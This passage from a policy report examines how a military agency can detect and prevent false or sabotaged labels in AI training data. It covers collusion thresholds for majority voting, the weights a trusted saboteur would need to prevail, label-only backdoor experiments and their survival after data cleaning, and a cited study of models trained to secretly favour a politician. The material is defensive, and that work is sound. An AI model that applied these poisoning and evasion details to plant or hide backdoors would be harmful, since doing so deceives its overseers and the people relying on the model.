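Here *n* is the number of raters, *T* is the number of items, η is the chance that the guarantee fails, and *c* is a fixed constant. The quantity κ is the raters' average competence. A rater who is right with probability ψ has a competence of (2ψ − 1)², so someone who is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.64 and someone who guesses scores 0. A rater who is wrong 90 percent of the time also scores 0.64, since the algorithm can reverse their votes.

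Colluders may not vote according to any fixed probability. If *b* of them coordinate their votes in the most harmful way, the error bound grows by *b* divided by the total competence of the honest raters. For 50 colluders among 1,000 raters, with the other 950 right 90 percent of the time, the added term is about 8 percent of items. The steps of the proof seem to allow several times that, so the ratio between cases is more informative than the figure itself. If the honest raters are right only 60 percent of the time, each one's competence drops from 0.64 to 0.04 and the added term becomes 16 times as large, so the guarantee no longer rules out anything. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the algorithm can tolerate a small, constant fraction of colluders or duplicate accounts.

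They also analyze raters who behave well to earn trust and then attack a single item. A second version of the algorithm weights each vote by the rater's estimated accuracy:

weight = ½ × ln(ψ / (1 − ψ))

A rater with a 90 percent record gets a weight of 1.10, and one with a 99 percent record gets 2.30. If many honest people rate every item, a few trusted attackers are extremely unlikely to prevail. But a labeling project may collect only three labels per item, and a saboteur with a 99 percent record would then outvote two honest labelers with 90 percent records, whose combined weight is 2.20. Ghosh and colleagues cap extreme estimates to keep their algorithm stable, and a cap would help here too. If the cap were 95 percent, the saboteur's weight would be 1.47, and the two honest labelers would win.

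*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) drops the assumption that most raters are honest. A manager wants to keep the best items from a large collection, much as a developer might keep the best half of the example answers that labelers wrote. A share α of raters is reliable. The rest can collude freely and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The software assigns items to raters at random, and the manager personally judges a small random sample.

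The manager needs a trusted sample of their own judgments because a hostile majority of raters could imitate an honest crowd. They could copy the honest raters' pattern of scores but shuffle which item gets which score, and the ratings alone would not reveal which group was honest. However, if at least 20 percent of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size whose members agree with one another. The manager can then use the sample to identify which group to believe.

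With at least 99 percent probability, the method finds a set of items whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most ε below that of the true best set. If β is the share of items to keep, the work required is on the order of:

- ratings from each person: 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)
- trusted judgments by the manager: log(1 / (α × β × ε)) / (β × ε²)

The number of ratings per person and the number of trusted judgments don't grow with the size of the collection, provided the number of raters grows with it. If a manager wants to keep half the items, 80 percent of raters are reliable and a loss of 0.1 is acceptable, the formulas give about 39,000 ratings per person and 640 trusted judgments, leaving out unknown constant factors. If only 40 percent of raters are reliable, the ratings per person increase eightfold, while the trusted judgments rise only to about 780. Steinhardt and colleagues say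 the number of ratings per person could probably be lowered, so the formulas are not staffing estimates. They do suggest that a modest number of trusted judgments can help a lot.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that a military developer would need to check. Reliable raters must make independent errors, and they must tend to rate an item higher than another when it is substantially better by the manager's standard. The manager also judges the sample after everyone else has finished, so that hostile raters can't adapt to it. The answers to gold items, by contrast, exist in advance and could leak.

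The methods in both papers mainly limit the overall error, which may not be enough for a rare subject. If a developer keeps 10,000 example answers and accepts an average loss of 0.01, the guarantee would still allow 100 of them to be worthless, and those could be all the answers about vessels that stop transmitting.

### Errors in the guideline

Voting can't correct a mistake in the guideline, such as the loose definition of a militant that Lavender's developers allegedly used. It can also make the effect stronger, because labelers who break a mistaken rule by accident and get the right answer are usually outvoted. Suppose five labelers each independently follow a mistaken rule about covered pickups 90 percent of the time. A single labeler would label 10 percent of those pickups correctly by accident, but a majority vote of the five would label only 0.9 percent correctly.

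Estimating labelers' reliability makes the problem worse. If a former tank commander correctly labels the pickups as farm vehicles when everyone else does not, the Dawid–Skene method would assign that person a low accuracy for the class and give their labels less weight.

The trusted judgments that Steinhardt and colleagues describe could expose such an error, but only if the manager judges the vehicles from better evidence than the guideline provides. A manager who consults the same guideline will agree with the largest group of labelers, all of whom are wrong.

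### Preferences and real minorities

Preference data often have no correct answer, unlike a question of fact such as whether a vehicle is an armored carrier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some tasks may have no single correct preference, and that people may want a cautious answer in a safety-critical field but dislike the same caution in casual conversation.

When honest labelers disagree about an item, colluders can pass off a false label as a minority view, and it takes fewer of them to change the result. Suppose honest planners shown the silent patrol boat choose to report first 60 percent of the time and to board at once 40 percent of the time. If 20 percent of labelers are colluders who always choose boarding, boarding wins 53 percent of majority votes among three labelers, up from 35 percent when everyone is honest. It wins more than half of these votes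 once colluders exceed one-sixth of the workforce. On a vehicle that honest labelers always recognize, colluders making up 20 percent of labelers would win only 10.4 percent of votes.

Voting also understates honest disagreement. If 60 percent of planners prefer reporting, a majority vote of three planners will favor it in 65 percent of comparisons, and a vote of 25 will favor it in 85 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores grows from 0.41 with single labels to 0.61 with three voters and 1.70 with 25. The reward model therefore learns that planners agree far more than they do. An officer who later asks about the boat may never see the argument that 40 percent of planners found more convincing.

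Removing labelers who seem unreliable can also have large effects. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out highly inconsistent labelers from preference data. This reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many responses are not real preferences, because people make up an opinion when asked for one. If so, the filtering may have improved the data. But whoever sets the cutoff for removal can change the majority judgment on many items without labeling any of them, so a second qualified person should check that decision as well.

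A developer can avoid discarding minority votes by training on each labeler's vote instead of the majority label. In tests by Wullschleger and colleagues, methods that learn from individual labels could classify items better than a model trained on majority votes, but none significantly improved both classification and the match between confidence and accuracy. Training on every vote also includes a saboteur's votes, which gives up some of the protection that majority voting provides.

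### Applying the definition of dual control

NIST also calls two-person control *dual authorization*. Its security control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve an action before it can happen. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating these duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Redundant labeling qualifies as dual authorization only if the labelers work independently, know enough to recognize a wrong label, and can keep it out of the training set.

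Whether labelers are independent of each other depends on how the contractor runs the work. If items are assigned at random, two colluders can't count on labeling the same one, which is also the purpose of rotation. The contractor must also verify that each account belongs to a different person, which is easier in an office than on an anonymous platform.

Adding labelers doesn't make up for a lack of competence. An agency could test labelers on the same kinds of items they will check, including the difficult ones, because someone who scores well on parked cars may still miss a launcher under a tree.

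The clearest way majority voting falls short of dual control is that one labeler cannot block a wrong label. Under the two-person rule, either person can halt the operation, but in a vote among three, two colluders can outvote an honest expert and put a false label into the training set. A rule closer to dual control would accept a label only if two qualified people independently agree on it, and would send every disagreement to a specialist. The colluders' false label would then get through without further review only if both people were colluders, which has probability *f*². That is 0.25 percent when 5 percent of labelers collude, 1 percent at 10 percent and 4 percent at 20 percent, in each case less than half the rate for a majority of three.

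The rule takes up specialists' time because they must settle disagreements between labelers. If two labelers are each right 90 percent of the time on a two-class question and make errors independently, they will disagree on 18 percent of items, or 1,800 of every 10,000. The specialist should have to choose one of the labels already given or find a second person who supports a new one. Otherwise the specialist could enter a label that nobody else had endorsed.

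Some projects already come fairly close to dual control. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) had two people label each sample in the first round. If they disagreed, two more people labeled it, and if no three of the four agreed, another two did. The additional labelers came from the same pool, though, and may have known no more than the first two.

Pressure to cut costs can weaken dual control. *Minority Reports* (2025) studies how a platform can save money by canceling labeling tasks that are probably redundant before anyone does them. If two of three labelers have already agreed, the third can't change the majority vote. But if the first two were colluding, the third might have been the only honest person to see the item, and their dissent would have given an investigator a starting point.

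The power to stop a label also has to last until training begins. An engineer who can edit the combined file after the vote can enter a false label alone, however many people voted on the original. The same is true of someone who can change how much weight the software gives each labeler.

Two independent, qualified analysts with the power to block a label can meet the full definition of dual control when labeling a vehicle in an aerial image. In the case of the silent patrol boat, they can meet it only if doctrine or law settles the matter, because otherwise neither can show that a ranking is wrong. When doctrine leaves the question open, a second officer can show only that another qualified person disagrees. The agency must then decide whose judgment the model should learn before anyone can call a label false.

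## Which audits find bad labels

Once an agency has decided on the right answer, it can audit labels against it at several points between labeling and the finished model. Early checks can stop a bad label before the model is trained on it. Later checks can find errors that the early ones missed, but the developer may then have to retrain the model.

### Gold items

Gold items check labelers while they work. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) describes a typical arrangement for an image task. Crowd workers had to score at least 85 percent on an exam before they could start. After that, each task had a 10 percent chance of being a gold item. The software blocked workers for wrong answers to gold items and for answering in less than a second, and it limited each worker to 200 tasks a day.

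A worker who did 200 tasks would see about 20 gold items. Someone who chose at random between two answers would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right, so gold items catch such carelessness within a day. But an honest labeler who gets 5 percent of items wrong has a 64 percent chance of missing at least one of the 20, so a contractor that blocked people after a single mistake would soon lose most of its good labelers.

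Gold items work less well against sabotage aimed at a rare type of vehicle. If the type makes up 1 percent of the images and the gold items are a typical mix, a labeler will see it about once in every 100 gold items, and one wrong answer looks like a slip. If the contractor chooses the gold items so that ten in every 100 show the rare type, a labeler who gets all ten wrong will stand out even if their other answers are perfect.

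Preference data can have gold items too. The method in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) selects pairs of answers where a well-trained reward model is most certain which is better. In a test with 90 labelers, those who got these pairs right were more accurate on other questions. The gold pairs separated good labelers from poor ones better than attention checks, which contain an explicit instruction on how to answer.

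However, the pairs a reward model scores with the most confidence are usually the easy ones. A labeler could get all of them right and still judge poorly whether to board the silent patrol boat. If the reward model learned a mistake from earlier labelers, some gold answers may repeat it, and the contractor would penalize labelers who answered correctly.

Gold items add a moderate cost. If one task in ten is a gold item, the contractor pays for about 11 percent more tasks to get the same number of usable labels. A specialist also has to determine the correct answers for the gold items. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* used about 2,000 gold images, which would take a specialist about 100 hours to label at an assumed three minutes each.

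### Expert re-labeling of a random sample

After a batch is finished, an expert can label a random sample of it again. Suppose 0.5 percent of the labels are false and the expert reviews 600. The chance that the sample contains at least one false label is:

1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

When 0.5% of labels are false, the chance that a random sample of 600 includes at least one false label is nearly the same for a dataset of 50,000 labels as for one of 5 million, so large projects need to check only a small share of their labels. But the expert also has to recognize the false label. If the expert recognizes a share *r* of false labels, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.005 × *r*)⁶⁰⁰.

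| Share of false labels the expert recognizes | Chance of finding at least one in 600 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 598 |
| 80% | 91% | 748 |
| 50% | 78% | 1,197 |
| 20% | 45% | 2,995 |

A developer can estimate *r* by adding known wrong labels to the expert's sample. It should also hide the existing labels until the expert has answered, because people tend to accept a plausible label already on the screen.

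Checking a sample of labels helps estimate how many are false but corrects few of them. If 500 labels in a dataset of 100,000 were false, an expert who checked 600 labels would correct about three. If the labelers also made honest mistakes on 5 percent of items, the sample would contain about 30 of those, and the three deliberate errors would look much the same. Even if an expert who makes no mistakes finds no errors in the sample, the developer can be only 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.5 percent of the labels in the dataset are false.

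How the developer draws the sample matters as much as its size. A missing box has no label to review, so the expert must search whole images for vehicles that nobody marked. To detect sabotage of a rare vehicle type, the developer also needs a separate sample of that type. Suppose the 100,000 vehicles include 1,000 armored carriers, and a saboteur has labeled half of them as trucks. A random sample of 600 vehicles will include about six carriers, while a random sample of ten carriers has a 99.9 percent chance of including a false label. But the developer can't find all the carriers by searching for the label "armored carrier," because that search would miss the ones labeled as trucks. It needs other evidence, such as reports of where carriers were parked or the predictions of a model trained on different labels.

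An expert who spends three minutes on each label can review 600 labels in 30 hours, but would need 5,000 hours to review all 100,000. The review can also expose an error in the guideline, but only if the expert works from better evidence.

### Statistics on each labeler

If several people label each item, a contractor can calculate how often each person agrees with the others. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinions on Reddit, used this method to find careless workers. Eight people labeled each post. The researchers had expected an agreement score of about 0.80, but the first two batches of 1,000 posts scored 0.75 and 0.71. When they looked at individual records, they found that several of the busiest workers had been labeling posts without reading them.

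All of these workers had passed the platform's usual screening, which required at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98 percent approval rate. According to *Brexit Means Brexit*, approval rates are a poor guide because many customers don't reject bad work for fear of getting a bad review themselves. The researchers therefore compared each worker's labels with the majority label from the other seven. They removed the labels of anyone who agreed less than 25 percent of the time and had those posts labeled again.

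That cutoff is lenient. If the task offered three choices (for Brexit, against it, or neither), someone guessing at random would agree with the majority about a third of the time and would usually pass. A stricter cutoff would catch more guessers but would also remove more honest people with unusual opinions.

An overall agreement rate won't reveal a saboteur who mislabels only one type of vehicle, so the contractor also needs a rate for each labeler on each type. These rates are based on fewer labels, so they produce false alarms. An honest labeler who recognizes a type 90 percent of the time has a 1 percent chance of getting two out of two wrong. If 40 such labelers each label two vehicles of each of 50 equally difficult types, about 20 of the 2,000 combinations would look this bad by luck. Getting five out of five wrong is much stronger evidence, because an honest labeler would do so only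 once in 100,000 tries.

The calculations take very little computing once the labels exist, but collecting eight labels per item is expensive. A contractor that collects only two per item can still count how often each labeler disagrees with the others who labeled the same items. Neither method finds an error in the guideline, and the labeler who disagrees most may be the one specialist who noticed such an error, so someone should review the disputed items before removing any labeler.

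### Records of who labeled what

A record of who made each label can help an investigator use one discovered error to find others, though it can't show whether a label is right. Suppose the expert finds three false labels in the sample of 600, and the records show that one person made all three and labeled 2,500 of the 100,000 items. If that person made all 500 false labels, a fifth of their work is false, and reviewing 14 more of their labels would give the expert a 96 percent chance of finding another false one. Reviewing all 2,500 would take 125 hours.

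For this to work, each record needs at least the item, the label, the labeler's identifier and employer, the time, the guideline version, and any later change with the name of the person who made it. Auditors need the guideline version to tell errors caused by the guideline from errors specific to one labeler, which otherwise look alike. The guideline is the likely cause if many people's errors began on the day of a new version, but probably not if only one person's did.

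*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and allies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends that developers keep a ledger in which entries can be added but not erased. The original data should carry a digital signature, and whoever revises it later should sign the revision. The advice explicitly covers data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the database fails a certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database.

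Signing labels would expose an engineer who edited the combined labels after reviewers had approved them. It would be much less useful against the original labeler, who can sign a false label as easily as a true one. A signature from a rented account would also identify the wrong person.

In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend that more than one person authorize any change to a dataset. They also advise developers to be more suspicious of data they buy from outside companies, such as Scale AI. But they say more research is needed on how a supplier could prove that its data are sound, and they warn that many of these measures slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

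Storage is a small expense, since records for 1 million labels would fit in half a gigabyte at 500 bytes per label. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the Mercor breach showed that files on labelers can be exposed. A contractor can reduce the risk by using pseudonymous identifiers in the training records and keeping the list of real names elsewhere.

### Automated screening

Software can examine every label, which people rarely have time to do. One simple method trains a model on the labels and then looks for items where the model's error is still high, on the theory that false labels are harder to learn. Its weakness is that the model has learned from the same labels it is supposed to check.

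In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) used Jha and colleagues' label-only backdoor to measure how much this matters. They changed 1,500 of the 50,000 labels (3 percent) in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Their first screening method compared each image with its 20 nearest neighbors, the images that a model represents most similarly, and flagged a label as suspicious if most of the neighbors had a different one.

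The researchers kept the screening method the same and changed only the model that decided which images were similar. A detection score of 0.5 meant the method did no better than chance, and 1 meant it ranked every false label as more suspicious than every correct one. In a test where the backdoor made dogs look like cats, the score was 0.546 with a model trained on the false labels and 0.967 with a public image model that had not been trained on any of the labels. With a model trained on the correct labels, which a real developer wouldn't have, it was 0.995.

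Contractors that add AI agents to check their labels, as Enabled Intelligence is doing, should therefore use agents that were not trained on those labels. The same caution applies when a developer screens a batch of labels with a detector trained on earlier batches from the same labelers.

The public model may not do as well on military images. Dey and Islam note that it had been trained on web pictures much like those in CIFAR-10 and could already sort the CIFAR-10 images with 96.3 percent accuracy. They did not test satellite images. They also did not test object detectors, so their results do not show whether screening would find a vehicle that a labeler had left unmarked.

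Running the public model over all 50,000 images took less than five minutes, compared with 56 minutes to train the classifier once. The larger problem is that screening also flags correct labels. In the tests with dogs and cats, a method that compared each image with the average of each class had to flag 3,432 images to catch 90 percent of the false labels, and 2,082 of the flagged images had correct labels. When trucks were made to look like deer, it flagged only 69 correct labels. Armored carriers and tractors are probably closer to the dog and cat case, because they look more alike than trucks and deer do, and similar classes are harder to separate.

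Screening software can be faulty or altered. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing it with planted samples that the software should catch, much as gold items test a labeler. They also recommend requiring more than one person to approve any change to the software.

### Retraining without suspect data

A developer with a list of suspicious labels can delete those items and retrain the model. Dey and Islam did this after each kind of screening, three times for each result below. SPECTRE is an earlier method that looks for unusual patterns inside a model trained on the suspect labels. The class-average method used the public image model.

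| Backdoor | Screening method | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

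Deleting suspicious images removed the truck backdoor and improved ordinary accuracy, but it only weakened the dog backdoor. The model still misclassified 24.3 percent of the triggered dogs as cats, about four times the 6.1 percent for a model trained on correct labels. In tests of two other pairs of classes, roughly 24 percent of the backdoor's effect also remained.

Dey and Islam warn that a good detection score does not guarantee a clean retrained model. On the dog labels, Confident Learning, a standard method, scored 0.959 and the class-average method scored 0.951. But when each method deleted 2,728 images, the backdoor still worked 67 percent of the time after Confident Learning and 26 percent after class averages. The detection score covers the ranking of all 50,000 labels, but a developer deletes only the few percent at the top, and Confident Learning ranked fewer of the false labels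 there. A contractor that advertises a detection score should also report how a model behaved after retraining.

Deleting flagged images is risky for rare vehicles, because the software may flag correctly labeled pictures of them. Sending flagged images to a specialist, who could restore the correct label, would be safer. Dey and Islam tested only deletion.

Similar work on preference data gives smaller gains. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety. They used a second network to break the reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features, such as one that responds to harmful or discriminatory text. With help from GPT-4o, they identified 32 features closely related to safety. They then scored each pair by how much more strongly the winning answer showed the safe features than the losing answer did, and removed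 the pairs with the lowest scores.

Removing the lowest 4 percent, or about 4,100 pairs, raised the smaller model's score on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 6 to 10 percent still helped, but less. Shi and colleagues suggest that removing more also discards unusual borderline cases that the model needs. Part of the smaller model's gain may be chance, since removing 4 percent at random raised its score to 93.0.

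Shi and colleagues did not test whether this kind of removal repairs a sabotaged dataset. They also took the features from a reward model trained on the pairs under review, the arrangement that worked badly for Dey and Islam. Their results support using such scores to choose which pairs an expert should read, but they are weak evidence that the scores protect against an insider.

A developer can also limit the damage without identifying any false labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a version of DPO that calculates, before training, how much reversing each pair would change the model:

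impact = β × (distance between the features of the two answers)

Here β is the usual DPO penalty setting. A pair's impact is the same whichever answer the labeler chose, so a false label can't change it. The developer picks *K*, the largest number of reversed labels it expects, and removes the *K* pairs with the greatest impact. Another version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

The researchers tested both versions on 160,000 Reddit comparisons after reversing the labels on 30 percent of them. They measured how far each model's choices were from those of a model trained on the correct labels. When they reversed the labels with the greatest impact, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the gentler version and 0.018 for full removal. That test was close to the best case for removal, because the method deleted exactly the pairs with reversed labels. When the reversals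 served a particular goal, removal reduced the distance by only 9 percent compared with a similar method that kept every pair.

Choosing *K* is difficult because a developer rarely knows how many labels are false. If *K* is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the developer discards good data. When few labels were false, the method sometimes did more harm than good. The guarantee also applies only to a simplified model whose features never change, and even there it limits the damage but does not prove that the method improves on ordinary DPO. The method's general limit on the error in each training step is never lower than ordinary DPO's, because it has to allow for the honest pairs the method removes.

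Retraining to correct errors in military fine-tuning usually takes a manageable amount of computing, as it did for InstructGPT. Errors in a commercial base model are harder to correct because the laboratory would have to repeat a much longer process, and a military customer can't delete labels it never received.

### Tests of the finished model

Testing the trained model is the last chance to find bad labels. A test can reveal any of the three sources of bad labels if it includes the affected cases and has correct answers. An outside team should therefore write the answers from independent evidence. Otherwise, the model may score well by repeating the guideline's mistakes.

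The team should report a separate score for each type of object, because a detector that misses every vehicle of a rare type can still score well overall. A score of zero for that type would make the failure obvious, but the developer would need the labeling records to find out whether the cause was a saboteur, a vague guideline or a shortage of examples.

Tests can still miss a backdoor or other behavior that appears only in unusual circumstances. Banerjee and Aarne consider tests of a model's answers alone inadequate for national security. They recommend testing at every stage of training and examining the model's internal workings as well. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested models trained to secretly favor a particular politician, and found that screening the dataset worked better than questioning the finished model.

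This is a reason for military buyers to get access to the data. Without that access, testing is an expensive substitute, because cleared specialists have to write new questions and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

### What official advice covers

The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners is the most relevant official advice. Besides signed records, it recommends checking data before accepting it, using software to find anomalies, cleaning the data before each round of training, and auditing it regularly. It also suggests adding accurate data to outnumber the false examples, though this probably does little against trigger phrases that never appear in the accurate data.

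The guidance is voluntary. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, states that defense contractors and owners of national security systems "are encouraged" to review the guidance.

Much of NSA's advice concerns data that has already been labeled. NSA tells developers to protect data from insider threats from the moment they receive it, but an outside labeler has usually finished by then. NSA does not mention gold items or giving the same item to several labelers. It recommends that buyers consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free of known compromised material. A contractor that never looked for false labels could truthfully sign such a certificate, so a buyer should also ask what checks the contractor made and what the results were.

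This advice is hard to compare with what the military requires from its labelers. NGA's public notice for its Scale AI contract gives no accuracy level, sample size or reviewer qualifications, and the full request for proposals for Sequoia is on a classified site. The law that orders a security framework for military AI does not set a labeling procedure either. RAND has defined security levels for protecting AI systems from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne argue that nobody has yet done so for tampering. They recommend that NIST write voluntary standards.

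### A combined procedure

The following procedure combines the checks above with the two-person rule. None of the studies described here tested it as a whole. Within a project, the guideline author, labeler, adjudicator and auditor are all different people.

1. **Approve the guideline.** The author writes it, and a second specialist tries it on real cases with known answers. Labelers can't use a new version until that specialist approves it.
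2. **Label each item twice.** Software assigns every item at random to two qualified labelers from different employers, who can't see each other's answers. One task in ten is a gold item, with extra ones for rare and dangerous types.
3. **Settle disagreements.** An adjudicator chooses between the two labels. If both seem wrong, a second specialist must approve the new one.
4. **Keep signed records.** Each record includes the labelers, the guideline version and every later change. Two people must approve any change to a finished label or to the screening software.
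5. **Screen and audit.** Software that did not learn from these labels checks all of them and sends suspicious ones to the adjudicator. An auditor who works for neither contractor re-labels 600 random items, along with a separate sample of rare types.
6. **Test the model.** The auditor's team writes the test answers and reports the results for each type of vehicle or question.

The second and third steps provide dual control over ordinary labels if both labelers are competent. The audit then shows whether that control is working. Using two employers helps if a hostile group has entered only one of them, because two of its members would never label the same item. It also makes one company's poor training less likely to affect both labels. The agency still has to check that nobody works for both companies. Adding a second employer also lets more people see classified images, which increases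 the risk of leaks.

The table gives the estimated work for 100,000 vehicles, assuming one minute per label and three minutes per specialist decision. The disagreement rate is the 18 percent calculated earlier for two labelers who are each right 90 percent of the time.

| Task | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels for each vehicle | Labelers | 3,333 |
| Gold items | Labelers | 370 |
| Settling 18,000 disagreements | Adjudicators | 900 |
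| Re-labeling 1,000 vehicles | Auditors | 50 |
| **Total** | | **4,653** |

Labeling each vehicle once without any checks would take 1,667 hours, so the full procedure takes about 2.8 times as much work. That estimate excludes time spent on guidelines, flagged labels and model tests. Better training would reduce the total. If labelers were right 95 percent of the time, they would disagree on 9.5 percent of vehicles, and the adjudicators' time would fall to 475 hours.

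An agency may find it harder to get cleared specialists than funding. Settling the disagreements on 1 million vehicles would occupy between five and six people full time, at 1,600 working hours a year each. They would have to know the vehicles and, for classified images, hold the right clearance. Many would be analysts the agency needs for other work, and clearing new people can take months. The agency would need less of their time if it used commercial images where possible and applied the full procedure only to weapons and military vehicles. For trees and buildings, single labels with gold items and a random audit would probably be enough.

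The delay should be shorter than the extra hours of labeling, because the two labelers can work at the same time. Disagreements and guideline changes are more likely to cause delays. If a new type of vehicle appears during a conflict, waiting a week for an approved guideline could do more harm than a few bad labels. Labelers could start at once under a provisional guideline, and the developer could keep those labels out of training until the second specialist has approved the guideline.

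Preference data would take more specialist time. If two labelers disagreed as often as OpenAI's contractors did, a set of 42,500 comparisons would produce about 11,600 disagreements. Adjudicators who spent six minutes on each disagreement would need about 1,160 hours, nearly as long as one labeler would take to rank the whole set at 30 comparisons an hour. Where doctrine doesn't settle a case, the agency should write its decision into the guideline so that the auditor can check whether the labels follow it. A second specialist must approve that decision.
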